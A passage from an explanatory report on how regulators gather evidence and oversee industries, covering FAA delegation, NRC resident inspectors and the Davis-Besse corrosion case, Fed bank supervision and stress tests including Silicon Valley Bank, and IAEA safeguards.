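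The MAX case seems inconsistent with the high rating that Stein and colleagues gave aviation for public involvement. The FAA writes the rules and keeps a large staff, and a Boeing employee who approves a design is legally acting for the government. A regime can therefore be public in law while a company's employees make most of the decisions. One has to trace a particular decision to find out who actually judges the evidence.

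Supporters of delegation argue that the FAA has no practical alternative. View from the Wing estimates that the agency has roughly 400 certification engineers, while Boeing has 40,000 or more engineers. An aircraft has to meet a vast number of requirements, whereas a drug trial may have one main outcome. Boeing's engineers also know the aircraft best, and many decisions are routine. If the FAA made all of them, its experts would have less time for the difficult ones.

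Direct review by the agency can also miss serious risks. In 2013, batteries on two Boeing 787s overheated, and investigators found that Boeing's safety assessment had not considered the worst effects of a battery fire. The FAA had reviewed the assessment and did not catch the omission.

Aviation's safety record also supports delegation. In the 20 years before 2018, the death rate on American commercial flights fell by 95 per cent, according to FAA figures cited by the Senate Commerce Committee. In 2017, scheduled flights worldwide carried 4.1 billion passengers, of whom about 50 died, or 12.2 per billion. The FAA delegated work throughout this period, so delegation is compatible with very safe flying.

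But the record also reflects many other causes of safety, including better training, air traffic control and the lessons of earlier accidents. Most of it comes from flights on long-established designs, so it is much weaker evidence of whether a manufacturer's employees can be trusted to judge a new system. The two MAX crashes killed 346 people, about seven times the worldwide total for 2017.

One compromise, which the 2020 law tries to ensure, is for the regulator to judge whatever is new or critical and delegate the rest. This works only if the regulator knows which features are new. Boeing's employees described MCAS as part of an existing system because they expected a new one to attract more scrutiny. A regulator that delegates routine work therefore needs enough access and expertise to decide for itself what is routine.

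## Nuclear power: resident inspectors and the regulator's own research

American nuclear regulators have more of that access and expertise than aviation regulators do. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's civilian reactors, keeps inspectors at every operating plant and pays for its own experiments and computer models. It works to prevent accidents and sabotage, whereas the International Atomic Energy Agency uses safeguards to check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons.

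Access and expertise were not enough at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio. Over several years, acid ate through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid while NRC inspectors worked on site.

### Resident inspectors

The NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, began posting inspectors to plants as a trial in June 1974. The NRC adopted the practice in 1977 and assigned 20 inspectors in 1978. It moved faster after March 1979, when part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. By 1981 every operating plant had resident inspectors, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*.

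One aim of the programme was to rely less on paperwork. In an early account, the NRC reported that it had come to depend less on records because an inspector was there to watch the work.

The NRC said it had about 150 resident inspectors in 2022, with at least two at each plant and some at fuel factories and construction sites. An inspector might read the operators' log in the control room, watch a test of a backup pump, and then check whether the plant has fixed a fault its staff recorded. Employees can bring safety concerns to the inspectors, who sometimes work nights and weekends. Specialists from the NRC's four regional offices visit to examine subjects such as engineering and radiation protection.

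NRC regulations require the company to give resident inspectors the same immediate access as its own employees, subject to the usual security and radiation checks. The company may not warn staff that an inspector is on the way.

To limit capture, the NRC moves inspectors to another plant after seven years at most. They must disclose any earlier relationship with people who work there, and the agency discourages them from attending social events with plant employees.

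Resident inspectors mostly watch the company's tests instead of running their own. Watching a pump start is better evidence than a report that it started.

### When performance worsens

Since 2000 the NRC has used the Reactor Oversight Process to decide how closely to watch each plant. It replaced an older system that critics considered inconsistent and subjective. The NRC carries out a basic programme of inspections at every plant, and each plant reports performance indicators, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns.

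The NRC gives each indicator and inspection finding a colour. For most faults in reactor equipment, the colour depends on how much the fault raises the estimated chance of core damage. An increase of less than 1 in a million per year is green. White goes up to 1 in 100,000, yellow up to 1 in 10,000, and anything higher is red.

A plant with only green results gets the basic programme. A white result usually brings an extra inspection to find out why the problem happened and whether the company has fixed it. Worse or repeated problems bring bigger inspection teams and meetings with senior officials, and the NRC can order a plant to shut down. If a plant stays shut because of poor performance, the NRC moves it to a separate inspection process.

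Companies can therefore predict roughly how the NRC will respond. But someone first has to notice the fault and then estimate how much it matters.

### Probabilistic risk assessment

The estimate comes from probabilistic risk assessment. Engineers list the events that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe or a power cut, and estimate how often each occurs. They then draw an event tree, which branches according to whether each safety system works, and multiply the probabilities along each path.

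Suppose a plant loses power from the grid once every 20 years on average, or 0.05 times a year. Either of its two diesel generators can run the cooling pumps, and each fails to start 1 time in 50. If the failures are independent, both generators fail with probability 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004. Workers then have a 90 per cent chance of restoring power before the core overheats.

| After the plant loses grid power | Calculation | Frequency per year |
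|---|---|---|
| At least one generator starts | 0.05 × 0.9996 | 0.04998 |
| Both generators fail, but workers restore power in time | 0.05 × 0.0004 × 0.9 | 0.000018 |
| Both generators fail and the core overheats | 0.05 × 0.0004 × 0.1 | 0.000002 |

In this invented example, the core overheats about once in 500,000 years. A real assessment adds up the frequencies of many such paths. The method partly avoids the problem of measuring rare disasters, because generator failures are common enough to count even though core melts are rare.

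The weakest assumption in the example is that the generators fail independently. If 5 per cent of each generator's failures have a cause that stops both, such as contaminated fuel, the chance of losing both rises to 0.001 + 0.019², or about 0.00136. The core then overheats about once in 147,000 years, more than three times as often as when the failures are independent. At Fukushima in Japan in 2011, an earthquake cut off the grid and the tsunami that followed disabled all but one of the plant's diesel generators.

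Engineers can add the shared causes they think of to the calculation, but the total still leaves out any way to fail that nobody has imagined. The first full assessment of American reactors, the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), drew attention to small leaks and operators' mistakes, both of which later contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island. But in 1978 an NRC-appointed review group found that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its numbers.

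Probabilistic risk assessment is most reliable for reactors with long operating records. In March 2026 the NRC completed Part 53, a voluntary licensing route for advanced reactors that relies on these assessments much more than the older routes do. According to Campbell (2026), in *Navigating Nuclear*, the NRC expects them to cover risks from novel fuels and coolants, even though there are fewer past failures from which to estimate those risks.

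### The NRC's own models and experiments

When Congress created the NRC in 1974, it gave the agency a research office. National laboratories do much of the office's work under contract. The NRC calls some of this work confirmatory research because it is meant to check companies' claims.

The NRC has its own computer programs for simulating how water and heat move through a reactor and how a core melts. If a company submits a calculation of how its emergency cooling would perform, NRC staff can simulate the same accident with their own program. The agency also keeps a separate risk model of each plant, which it uses to assess inspection findings. These models are only partly independent, because they use design information and failure records from the companies.

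The NRC's rule on emergency cooling shows how its research can change its requirements. If a large pipe breaks, a reactor quickly loses its cooling water, and emergency pumps must refill it before the metal casing around the fuel gets too hot. In 1970 and 1971, government engineers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a small model with electric heaters. Most of the emergency water flowed out through the break without reaching the core.

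Nobody knew whether a full-size reactor would do the same. After long public hearings, the Atomic Energy Commission adopted a cautious rule at the end of 1973. The rule required the casing to stay below 2,200°F (1,204°C), and companies had to calculate its temperature using pessimistic assumptions, such as that the fuel would give off 20 per cent more heat after shutdown than the standard figure.

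Researchers then spent more than a decade testing those assumptions. In Idaho they built a small reactor, the Loss-of-Fluid Test facility, and simulated pipe breaks in it while instruments recorded the fuel's temperature. German and Japanese partners tested bigger equipment without nuclear fuel, including a full-size reactor vessel. The results showed that the fuel's casing would stay much cooler than in the pessimistic calculations.

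In 1988 the NRC changed the rule and published the evidence in its *Compendium of ECCS Research for Realistic LOCA Analysis*. The revised rule kept the temperature limit but let companies use realistic calculations if they estimated the uncertainty and showed a high probability of staying below the limit.

The research led the regulator to relax a rule, so an agency's own evidence doesn't always mean more work for companies. It also gave the NRC measurements to check any company's model against. But the new rule came about 17 years after the worrying test, which would be too slow for a technology that changes every few years.

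### Davis-Besse

The water in a reactor like Davis-Besse's contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. Metal tubes pass through the reactor's steel lid. If one cracks, water seeps out and evaporates, leaving acid that can corrode the lid.

In 2001, after engineers found cracked tubes at another plant, the NRC asked the owners of similar reactors to inspect theirs by the end of the year or explain why they could safely wait. FirstEnergy, the owner of Davis-Besse, asked to wait until its refuelling shutdown at the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the reactor down sooner, but the agency agreed to let it run until mid-February.

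In March, workers found a hole the size of a pineapple in the lid. Only a steel lining less than a third of an inch thick still held back the water, and it had begun to bulge and crack. If it had burst and the backup systems had also failed, the core would probably have melted.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined why the NRC had missed the corrosion. According to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), resident inspectors had seen several signs of it, including boric acid on the lid and air monitors clogged with the acid. But they did not realise how serious this could be, so they did not fully report it to colleagues who might have recognised the danger.

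Nuclear Engineering International reported that an NRC inspection team found evidence that the corrosion had begun by 1998. Inspectors therefore had years to notice it, and more frequent visits would have helped little.

Their superiors did not expect such damage either. *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation* reports that in 1993 the industry concluded, and the NRC agreed, that severe corrosion of a lid was unlikely because someone would find the leak first. The NRC also rated FirstEnergy a good performer, so it inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions.

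GAO also criticised the decision to let the reactor run until February. The NRC had no guidance for deciding whether to shut a plant down, so it used guidance meant for licence changes. It calculated the risk of waiting without analysing the uncertainty, which GAO's consultants thought was so large that the estimate had doubtful value. They also found that the estimate was too low, yet even that estimate exceeded the level of risk the NRC normally accepted.

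The agency's own task force concluded that the damage was preventable. In *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, the blame falls on three failures:

- The NRC, FirstEnergy and the industry did not learn enough from problems at other reactors.
- FirstEnergy did not make sure that safety problems got proper attention.
- The NRC did not use information it already had when it assessed the plant.

The task force made 51 recommendations, and NRC managers accepted all but two. The agency improved inspectors' training and required more thorough examinations of reactor lids. In 2004, GAO still thought the NRC had no adequate way to spot early signs that a plant's safety was getting worse, but the NRC disagreed that it needed to do more.

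GAO did not examine FirstEnergy's conduct because a criminal investigation was under way. In 2006 the company agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution, and accepted that the government could prove employees had knowingly misled the NRC about the reactor's condition. So part of the evidence for delaying the shutdown was false. But the inspectors had access to evidence at the plant that contradicted the company's claims, and the NRC failed to connect the two.

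Davis-Besse does offer some support for public oversight. After noticing cracks at one plant, the NRC asked other plants about the same fault, which a single company has less reason to do. Its request brought Davis-Besse's shutdown forward by about six weeks. To catch the corrosion years earlier, the agency would have needed inspectors who knew what the deposits could mean, or a routine for passing inspectors' observations to someone who did.

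### The cost of strict regulation

Critics argue that the NRC has made nuclear power too expensive and kept safer reactors off the market. In *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990), the physicist Bernard Cohen claimed that constantly tightening rules had quadrupled the cost of a plant, after adjusting for inflation. Rule changes during construction were especially expensive because builders had to redo finished work while paying interest on their loans.

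President Donald Trump adopted this objection in his executive order *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (May 2025). He said the NRC had tried to protect people from remote risks without considering the cost. He also pointed out that other sources of energy do harm, for example through pollution. This is a strong point, because reactor rules that lead a country to burn more coal can cause deaths even if they prevent some accidents.

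According to the order, 133 of the reactors that the government authorised between 1954 and 1978 were completed, but only two authorised since then have entered commercial operation. Refusals by the NRC explain little of this gap. Between 2012 and 2018 it licensed 14 large reactors at eight sites, but companies have finished only two. Cheap natural gas and weak growth in electricity demand made the rest unattractive, though the expected cost of meeting NRC rules may have contributed.

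International comparisons show that high costs are not inevitable. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, collected figures for 349 reactors in seven countries. Costs rose rapidly in the United States but much less in many other places, and they fell in South Korea. This fits the claim that American policy was at fault, but these countries also differ in wages, management and how often they build the same design. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2017) replied that the study left out interest during construction and that nobody had independently audited the Korean figures.

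*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (2020), by Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, examines American costs more directly, breaking them down into categories such as materials, labour and engineering. More than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs such as supervising workers. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around a reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. Safety rules explained only part of that increase, as builders had also become much less productive. Some of the extra supervision may itself have been a response to safety rules, so the exact effect of regulation can't be calculated from the study. Still, the findings suggest that Cohen's explanation is too simple.

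The claim about safer designs is also partly true. NuScale, an American company, designed a small reactor that can cool itself without outside power. The company says it spent more than $500 million preparing its application, and the NRC certified the design in January 2023, about six years after NuScale applied. Later that year, NuScale's first planned project was cancelled after costs rose and too few local utilities signed up. But the review also dealt with a real safety question. Expert advisers asked whether water containing too little boron could restart the nuclear reaction after an accident, and NuScale changed the design.

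Most of these complaints concern licensing and design changes and have little to do with resident inspectors. Until recently, the basic inspection programme took about 2,000 hours a year at a typical two-reactor plant. At the NRC's rate of a little over $300 an hour, that costs roughly $600,000 a year, while the plant sells hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of electricity. This figure excludes the time plant staff spend dealing with inspectors. An agency could speed up licensing without cutting inspections.

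### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

The executive order required the NRC to do both. The NRC must decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, reconsider its radiation limits, reduce its staff and revise its inspections to cut "unnecessary burdens". It had until late November 2026 to finish rewriting its regulations. In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress had already told it to become more efficient.

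Inspections changed first, in July 2025, when the NRC told inspectors to check only the minimum number of items that each procedure allows. In March 2026 the commissioners approved further cuts, which NRC staff had set out in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026). Together, the changes reduce direct inspection at a typical two-reactor plant by 38 per cent, from 2,012 hours a year to about 1,250. Each plant keeps at least two resident inspectors.

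The NRC dropped five of the resident inspectors' procedures, including those on flood protection and maintenance, and moved their most important parts into other procedures. The dropped procedures had uncovered few problems, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). The NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) records that the commissioners also decided a team should inspect each plant's engineering every three years instead of annually. The team that checks how well a plant finds and fixes its own faults will now have two members instead of four, visit every three years and cover a narrower range of questions.

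Staff justified the cuts by pointing to better performance since 2000. The annual number of events that could have led to core damage had fallen by about 60 per cent, and the number of sudden reactor shutdowns by about half. But inspections may have caused some of the improvement, and a procedure that rarely finds anything may still encourage a plant to be careful. Davis-Besse also looked like a good performer while its reactor lid was corroding.

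The commissioners told staff to study the combined effects of the changes within two years of the final rules, and said they could adjust inspections if safety declined significantly. That is a sensible precaution, but fewer inspections will make a decline harder to detect.

The NRC has long run mock attacks on plants to test their guards. In April 2026 the commissioners voted to phase out these NRC-led exercises by 2028, after which the plants' owners will lead the drills and the NRC will observe, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026).

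Licensing is also changing. In October 2026 the NRC completed a rule that lets companies reuse data from reactors that the Departments of Energy and Defense have tested. Critics fear that secrecy and different safety standards could weaken civilian oversight, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*. The NRC replies that it will still review every application independently and keep the same safety standards. A rule published in November sets strict deadlines for hearings in which people contest a licence, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026).

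Other parts of the rewrite were unfinished. One proposal from July 2026 ran to 553 pages, according to POWER's *Executive Order 14300*. gHale (2026) reported in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* that the broad overhaul of licensing and oversight was still a proposal in September and would apply to existing plants as well as new ones.

Faster reviews will depend on experienced staff, and the NRC has been losing them. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that those who had left were "the very senior, most experienced folks". The White House has proposed cutting almost 200 more full-time jobs.

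The agency is also reducing outside scrutiny of its research. Its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the group that questioned NuScale's design, has reviewed the NRC's safety research every three years. In November 2026 the NRC issued a rule to end those reviews and focus the committee on new or notable safety issues, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). The rule takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives serious objections. Under the rule, the commissioners can still ask the committee to review a particular piece of research.

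## Banks: permanent supervisors and official stress tests

Bank regulators also assign staff permanently to particular companies, and they use their own models to test the largest banks. Banking offers more direct evidence than nuclear power on whether close supervision works. Reactor accidents are very rare, but the United States has thousands of banks, and some of their loans go bad every month, so researchers can compare closely supervised banks with similar banks that get less supervision.

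Governments supervise banks closely because one failure can set off others. A bank lends out most of the money its depositors can withdraw at any time. If too many depositors want their money back at once, the bank has to sell assets quickly, perhaps at a loss, and customers of other banks may panic too. A bank's main protection is its capital, the money from shareholders and past profits that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything.

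### Inside the largest banks

The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the American central bank, supervises banks' parent companies through twelve regional Reserve Banks. In *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions*, Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues (2017) describe how the New York Fed did this in the mid-2010s. They all worked there, so they had unusually good access, but they did not try to judge whether the supervision worked.

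In early 2016 the New York Fed oversaw twelve of the sixteen companies in the Fed's programme for the largest and most complex financial firms. Each company had its own team. In 2014 each team had the equivalent of 8 to 21 full-time staff, plus up to 18 specialists in particular risks, such as borrowers failing to repay.

The head of the supervisory team deals with the bank's chief executive and board, while other members meet the finance director, the heads of business lines and the internal auditors. Supervisors often ask several people the same question, because inconsistent answers can point to a problem. They mainly look for changes in the bank's reports, which range from daily to quarterly.

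If a team notices that a bank's lending to property developers has doubled, it might informally ask for extra data, interview managers and check a sample of the loans against the bank's own policy. It can also open a formal examination, with a written scope, a closing meeting and a report, but teams often prefer the informal route because it is quicker. Routine monitoring and other activities took about 60 per cent of staff time on these companies in 2014, and deeper work took the rest.

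The mildest formal criticism is a "matter requiring attention", which the bank must fix within a reasonable time. A more serious problem is a "matter requiring immediate attention". If the bank does too little, the Fed can negotiate a confidential agreement with it, issue a public order, fine it or restrict its growth.

Between January 2011 and November 2014, the New York Fed issued about 1,500 of these criticisms to the companies in the programme. It took only about 20 formal enforcement actions, the kind it usually makes public, so outsiders saw very little of what supervisors had found. Banks were slow to fix problems. About half of the "matters requiring attention" were still open at the end of the period, after an average of 1.7 years. The rest had taken an average of 1.4 years to resolve.

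In all of this, supervisors work largely with the bank's own evidence. The stress test is the main exception.

### How a stress test works

A stress test estimates how much a bank would lose in a severe recession. The Fed first ran one on the 19 largest American bank companies in 2009, during the financial crisis, and told ten of them to raise a total of $75 billion in capital. It now tests large banks regularly:

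1. The Fed writes a scenario. In 2025, unemployment rose to 10 per cent, house prices fell by a third and commercial property prices fell by 30 per cent.
2. Each bank sends the Fed detailed data on its loans, investments and income in a standard form.
3. The Fed runs the data through its own models to project the bank's losses and income over nine quarters.
4. The Fed finds the lowest level that the bank's capital would reach and uses it to set a capital requirement.

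Regulators measure a bank's capital against its assets, weighted so that a risky loan counts for more than a government bond. Suppose a bank has $100 billion of risk-weighted assets and $12 billion of capital, and the Fed's models show its capital falling to $9 billion. That fall equals 3 per cent of its risk-weighted assets. If the bank also plans to pay dividends worth 0.5 per cent of those assets over the next year, its "stress capital buffer" is 3.5 per cent.

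The Fed adds this buffer to a basic minimum of 4.5 per cent, so the bank must hold 8 per cent, or $8 billion. The buffer is at least 2.5 per cent, and the most important banks have a further surcharge. A bank whose capital falls into its buffer faces limits on dividends and bonuses.

The Fed devises the test and judges the results, and the banks supply the data, so a bank can't make the test easier by choosing a mild recession or an optimistic model. But the Fed can build its models only because it has records of how borrowers behaved in earlier recessions. The test can also miss dangers that the scenario leaves out.

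### Similar banks with different amounts of supervision

Supervisors spend the most time on large and troubled banks. A simple comparison of closely and lightly supervised banks would therefore make supervision look harmful even if it helped.

*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) avoided this problem by using the boundaries of the Fed's twelve districts, which have stayed the same since the Fed's early years although the banking industry has changed enormously. At the end of 2014, the largest bank company in the New York district had assets of $2.6 trillion, while the largest in the St Louis district had $26 billion. A $26 billion bank is therefore the top priority for supervisors in St Louis but would be a minor one in New York.

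Supervisors' time records from 2006 to 2014 confirmed that a bank's location affects how much attention it gets. Banks that ranked roughly in the top five of their district received at least twice as many hours of supervision as their size, complexity and condition would predict. The researchers matched these banks with similar ones that ranked lower in other districts, and compared the two groups over the years 1991 to 2014.

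The top-ranked banks had steadier earnings, and their share of loans that borrowers had stopped repaying properly was about 15 to 25 per cent lower. But these banks were no less profitable and did not grow significantly more slowly. Hirtle and colleagues estimate that 20 per cent more supervisory hours reduce the volatility of a bank's earnings by 9 to 10 per cent.

The two groups differed most in downturns. *How Does Supervision Affect Bank Performance during Downturns?* (Byambaa, Hirtle and colleagues, 2020) recommends judging supervision over a complete cycle, because a study covering only a few good years might have found hardly any benefit.

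This is good evidence, but it comes from medium-sized banks. The largest banks had no comparable banks in other districts, so every closely supervised bank in the matched sample had less than $100 billion in assets. Failures were also too rare to compare. A bank that dominates its region might be cautious for reasons other than close supervision, such as having a valuable business to protect. The researchers tried to account for this but could not rule it out.

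The cost of supervision is less clear. In a 2016 summary of their first results, Hirtle and colleagues reported that the closely supervised banks' shares were less risky but earned correspondingly less. The 2019 revision found no meaningful difference in returns. In *Bank Supervision*, a review of the wider research, Hirtle and Kovner found solid evidence that more intensive supervision reduces risk-taking, but less agreement on its cost.

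### A region that lost its supervisors

In the early 1980s, American savings and loan associations, which took deposits and mostly made home loans, had their own regulator with regional offices. In September 1983 the office for Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved from Little Rock to Dallas at short notice. Of the 48 employees in its supervision division, 37 resigned rather than move. Only two of those who stayed were field supervisors, and they had to cover almost 500 institutions.

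Kandrac and Schlusche (2018), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, treat the move as a natural experiment. The office moved to be near a major airport, so the move was unrelated to the condition of the region's lenders. The number of examinations per institution fell by 28 per cent, and many visits that used to last several days now took less than a day. Federally chartered lenders in the region still had to follow the same rules as those elsewhere.

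These lenders soon took more risks. By the end of 1985, risky property investments made up about 7 percentage points more of their assets than they would have without the move, judging by similar lenders elsewhere. They also grew 15 to 21 per cent faster. Their reported capital looked slightly better, but only because they relied more on accounting devices. Without these devices, it was about one percentage point lower.

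In early 1986 the regulator brought in 250 staff from other regions for six weeks, and the increase in risk-taking stopped. These staff knew nothing about the lenders, so supervisors apparently don't always need years of familiarity with a company to restrain it.

The region's heavy dependence on oil is an obvious alternative explanation. But risk-taking also rose in Arkansas, which produced little oil, compared with neighbouring Missouri, which was in another supervisory region. Commercial banks in the affected region had different supervisors and showed no such increase.

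Kandrac and Schlusche roughly estimate that the loss of supervision caused 24 additional failures, at a cost of about $5.4 billion. Keeping the 37 employees who left would have cost less than $8 million over two years, even at $100,000 each per year. Part of the cost of the failures arose because nobody closed failing lenders promptly. Lenders that failed in the region were about three times as likely as those that failed elsewhere to have been short of capital a year earlier.

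The study shows the danger of having almost no supervisors, but it provides little evidence on whether a team of 20 is better than a team of 15. Supervision was also unusually valuable at the time because the government had just allowed these lenders to make riskier investments, many of the lenders had little capital left to lose, and deposit insurance covered much of the loss if a gamble failed.

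### Two examiners, one bank

Many American banks have both a state and a federal supervisor. Since the mid-1990s, the two have usually taken turns examining each bank every 12 or 18 months. The law fixes the rotation, so a bank can't choose the more lenient examiner in a year when it is doing badly. Both supervisors use the same rules and rate banks from 1 (best) to 5 on capital, management and other aspects.

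*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compared the ratings that state and federal examiners gave the same banks. According to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, the study covered banks with less than $10 billion in assets from 1996 to 2010. Federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners, who partly reversed this by raising ratings more often. The gap was widest for management quality, which depends most on the examiner's judgement.

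The leniency seems to have harmed banks. States with softer examiners had more bank failures, although weak local economies could explain part of this, since they both cause banks to fail and make state examiners more lenient. The evidence from individual banks is stronger. A bank was more likely to get into severe trouble later if state examiners had been softer on it than federal examiners had.

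Banks reported more bad loans under federal examiners, whereas Hirtle and colleagues found fewer bad loans at closely supervised banks. Both results can be right, because a strict examiner first makes a bank admit to the bad loans it already has, and the bank may make fewer new ones over the years. Someone judging a new inspectorate by its first year of figures could easily conclude that it had made things worse.

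The studies of supervision and examination all suggest that supervisors' attention changes what banks do, even when the rules stay the same. None of them tests whether an agency should produce its own evidence, because the supervisors in these studies relied mostly on the banks' records.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, in California, mainly served technology start-ups and their investors. Its parent company's assets grew from $71 billion in 2019 to $211 billion in 2021, and the bank put much of the money into long-term bonds. When interest rates rose in 2022, those bonds lost value. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling some of them. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, about a quarter of all deposits, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

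The Fed had supervised the bank throughout. In April 2023 it published a review of its own work, led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision. The supervisors had found many problems:

| Date | What supervisors did |
|---|---|
| November 2021 | Made six findings about how the bank prepared for a shortage of cash |
| May 2022 | Made three findings about its board, risk management and internal audit |
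| August 2022 | Rated its governance "deficient" and began work on a confidential agreement to fix it |
| November 2022 | Criticised how it measured the risk from rising interest rates |
| March 2023 | Had 31 findings open and the agreement still in draft when the bank failed |

The supervisors largely failed to see the danger from interest rates, and still rated the bank's handling of this risk as satisfactory when it collapsed. Yet the bank's published accounts showed about $15 billion of unrecognised losses on bonds at the end of 2022, nearly as much as its capital. As at Davis-Besse, people had the evidence but did not grasp what it meant. The supervisors also did not expect customers to leave so quickly.

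Supervisors knew about the problems with cash and governance but did not act forcefully enough. The bank collapsed sixteen months after the first findings about cash. That delay was fairly normal, since it is close to the 1.4 years that large banks in New York typically took to resolve a finding a decade earlier. But that pace was too slow for a bank growing so fast.

Barr's review found that supervisors had hesitated partly because the Fed's leaders had wanted a lighter approach in the preceding years. Staff felt they needed more evidence and wider agreement before escalating a problem. In principle, supervisors could have pressed the bank in 2022, while it still had time, to hold more cash, raise capital or protect itself against rising rates.

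The official stress test would not have helped. Under the rules for fast-growing banks, Silicon Valley Bank would not have faced it until 2024. The main scenarios for 2022 and 2023 also assumed falling long-term interest rates, which would have raised the value of the bank's bonds.

### Capture and its remedies

Even an examiner who takes no bribes and doesn't want a job at a bank may gradually come to see things as its managers do. In 2009, the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review its supervision. He found that staff deferred too much to banks and were reluctant to speak up.

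One of the New York Fed's remedies is a five-year limit on how long supervisors stay with one company. The limit rarely forces a move, since team leaders at the largest firms had stayed for only about 2.3 years on average. Eisenbach and colleagues say rotation brings in people who don't share the team's assumptions. But if it takes a year to understand a giant bank, a leader who leaves after 2.3 years spends almost half that time learning.

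The New York Fed has also been moving its teams out of the banks' offices, partly to make them more independent. Staff spent about 55 per cent of their hours on site in 2014, down from roughly 90 per cent in the previous decade. About half of their work now compares several firms, which makes it harder for one team to treat its own bank's bad habits as normal. A committee from across the Fed approves the ratings of all the largest firms, usually at the same time.

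American law also sets a one-year cooling-off period before senior examiners can take a job at a bank they recently supervised. This removes the most immediate reward for leniency, though examiners can still hope for a job there after the year is up.

There is little direct evidence that any of these measures reduces capture. In a 2012 draft, Agarwal and colleagues reported that industry influence explained some of the differences in leniency between states. In the 2013 version, they found no support for the idea that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs in banking. They put more weight on concern for the local economy and on a shortage of money and skilled staff. If they are right, cooling-off periods would do little to make state examiners less lenient, and better funding might do more.

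There is better evidence for bringing in an outside examiner. State and federal agencies both supervised banks in every period until the agencies began taking turns. Agarwal and colleagues found that supervision became more lenient after that change. An outside examiner therefore seems to work best when the stricter agency is always present.

Europe offers indirect evidence. In 2014 the European Central Bank (ECB) took over supervision of the euro area's largest banks from national authorities. Altavilla, Boucinha and colleagues, in *Banking Supervision, Monetary Policy and Risktaking*, used loan records from 15 European registers and found that supervision above the national level reduced lending to risky firms. This may be because the ECB was further from national interests, but it may also have had better staff or methods.

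### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Michelle Bowman, who became the Fed's vice chair for supervision in June 2025, has narrowed supervisors' focus. Under principles the Fed published that November, supervisors are to concentrate on material financial risks and spend less time on a bank's procedures and paperwork. The Fed also planned to cut the supervision and regulation staff at its Washington headquarters by about 30 per cent by the end of 2026.

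Bowman argues that supervisors had become distracted by process and missed the risks that bring banks down. Silicon Valley Bank, which failed despite 31 open supervisory findings, is a good example. Barr, who opposes the changes, replies that poor management usually shows up before financial losses do, so supervisors who wait for a clear financial threat may act too late. The bank's collapse is also evidence for his argument, because supervisors had criticised its governance ten months earlier. The narrower focus could work if examiners reliably recognise the important risks, but they did not at Silicon Valley Bank.

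The studies can't show what the staff cuts will do. Hirtle and colleagues counted only hours worked by staff at the regional Reserve Banks, not at headquarters, and in the study of savings institutions, the affected region lost nearly all its supervisors. Still, both studies suggest that banks would take more risks if they were supervised much less, and the effect may not appear until the next downturn.

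In November 2025, the Fed also changed its ratings so that a large bank can count as "well managed" despite a deficient rating in one of three areas, which spares it some restrictions on expansion. Supporters say that one weakness should not outweigh sound finances. But Silicon Valley Bank's parent, whose only deficient rating was for governance, would have counted as well managed under the new rule.

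The stress tests are also changing. Banks have long complained that their requirements jump from year to year and depend on models they can't see, and industry groups sued the Fed over this in December 2024. In April 2025 the Fed proposed averaging each bank's results over two years. If a bank's losses implied a buffer of 3 per cent one year and 5 per cent the next, it would have to hold 4 per cent. This would make planning easier, but the requirement would rise more slowly when a bank became riskier.

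In October 2025 the Fed proposed publishing its models in full and inviting comments on them and on each year's scenarios. In February 2026 it decided to keep banks' existing buffers until 2027 so that it could first consider the comments on its models.

Publishing the models would let outside experts find mistakes, and it seems fair to let banks see how the Fed calculates a requirement that can cost them billions. Barr voted against the proposal because he feared that banks would shape their business to suit the test. A bank that knows the model underestimates losses on one type of loan has a reason to make more of those loans. The Fed could limit this by publishing its models but keeping the scenarios unpredictable, which would be harder if it also had to consult on the scenarios every year.

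## The IAEA: how an agency gathers its own evidence

The Fed devises its own stress test but takes most of the data from the banks. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body in Vienna, can't rely as heavily on data from governments, because a government might be hiding a weapons programme. IAEA inspectors therefore measure nuclear material themselves, seal it, monitor it with cameras, and send samples to the agency's own laboratories.

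The IAEA writes safety standards and sends experts to review a plant when a government invites them, but these standards and reviews are mostly advisory. Unlike the NRC, it does not license reactors and cannot shut one down. Its compulsory inspections, called safeguards, check whether nuclear material has been diverted to weapons. Accounting for all of a plant's plutonium does not show whether the plant is likely to have an accident.

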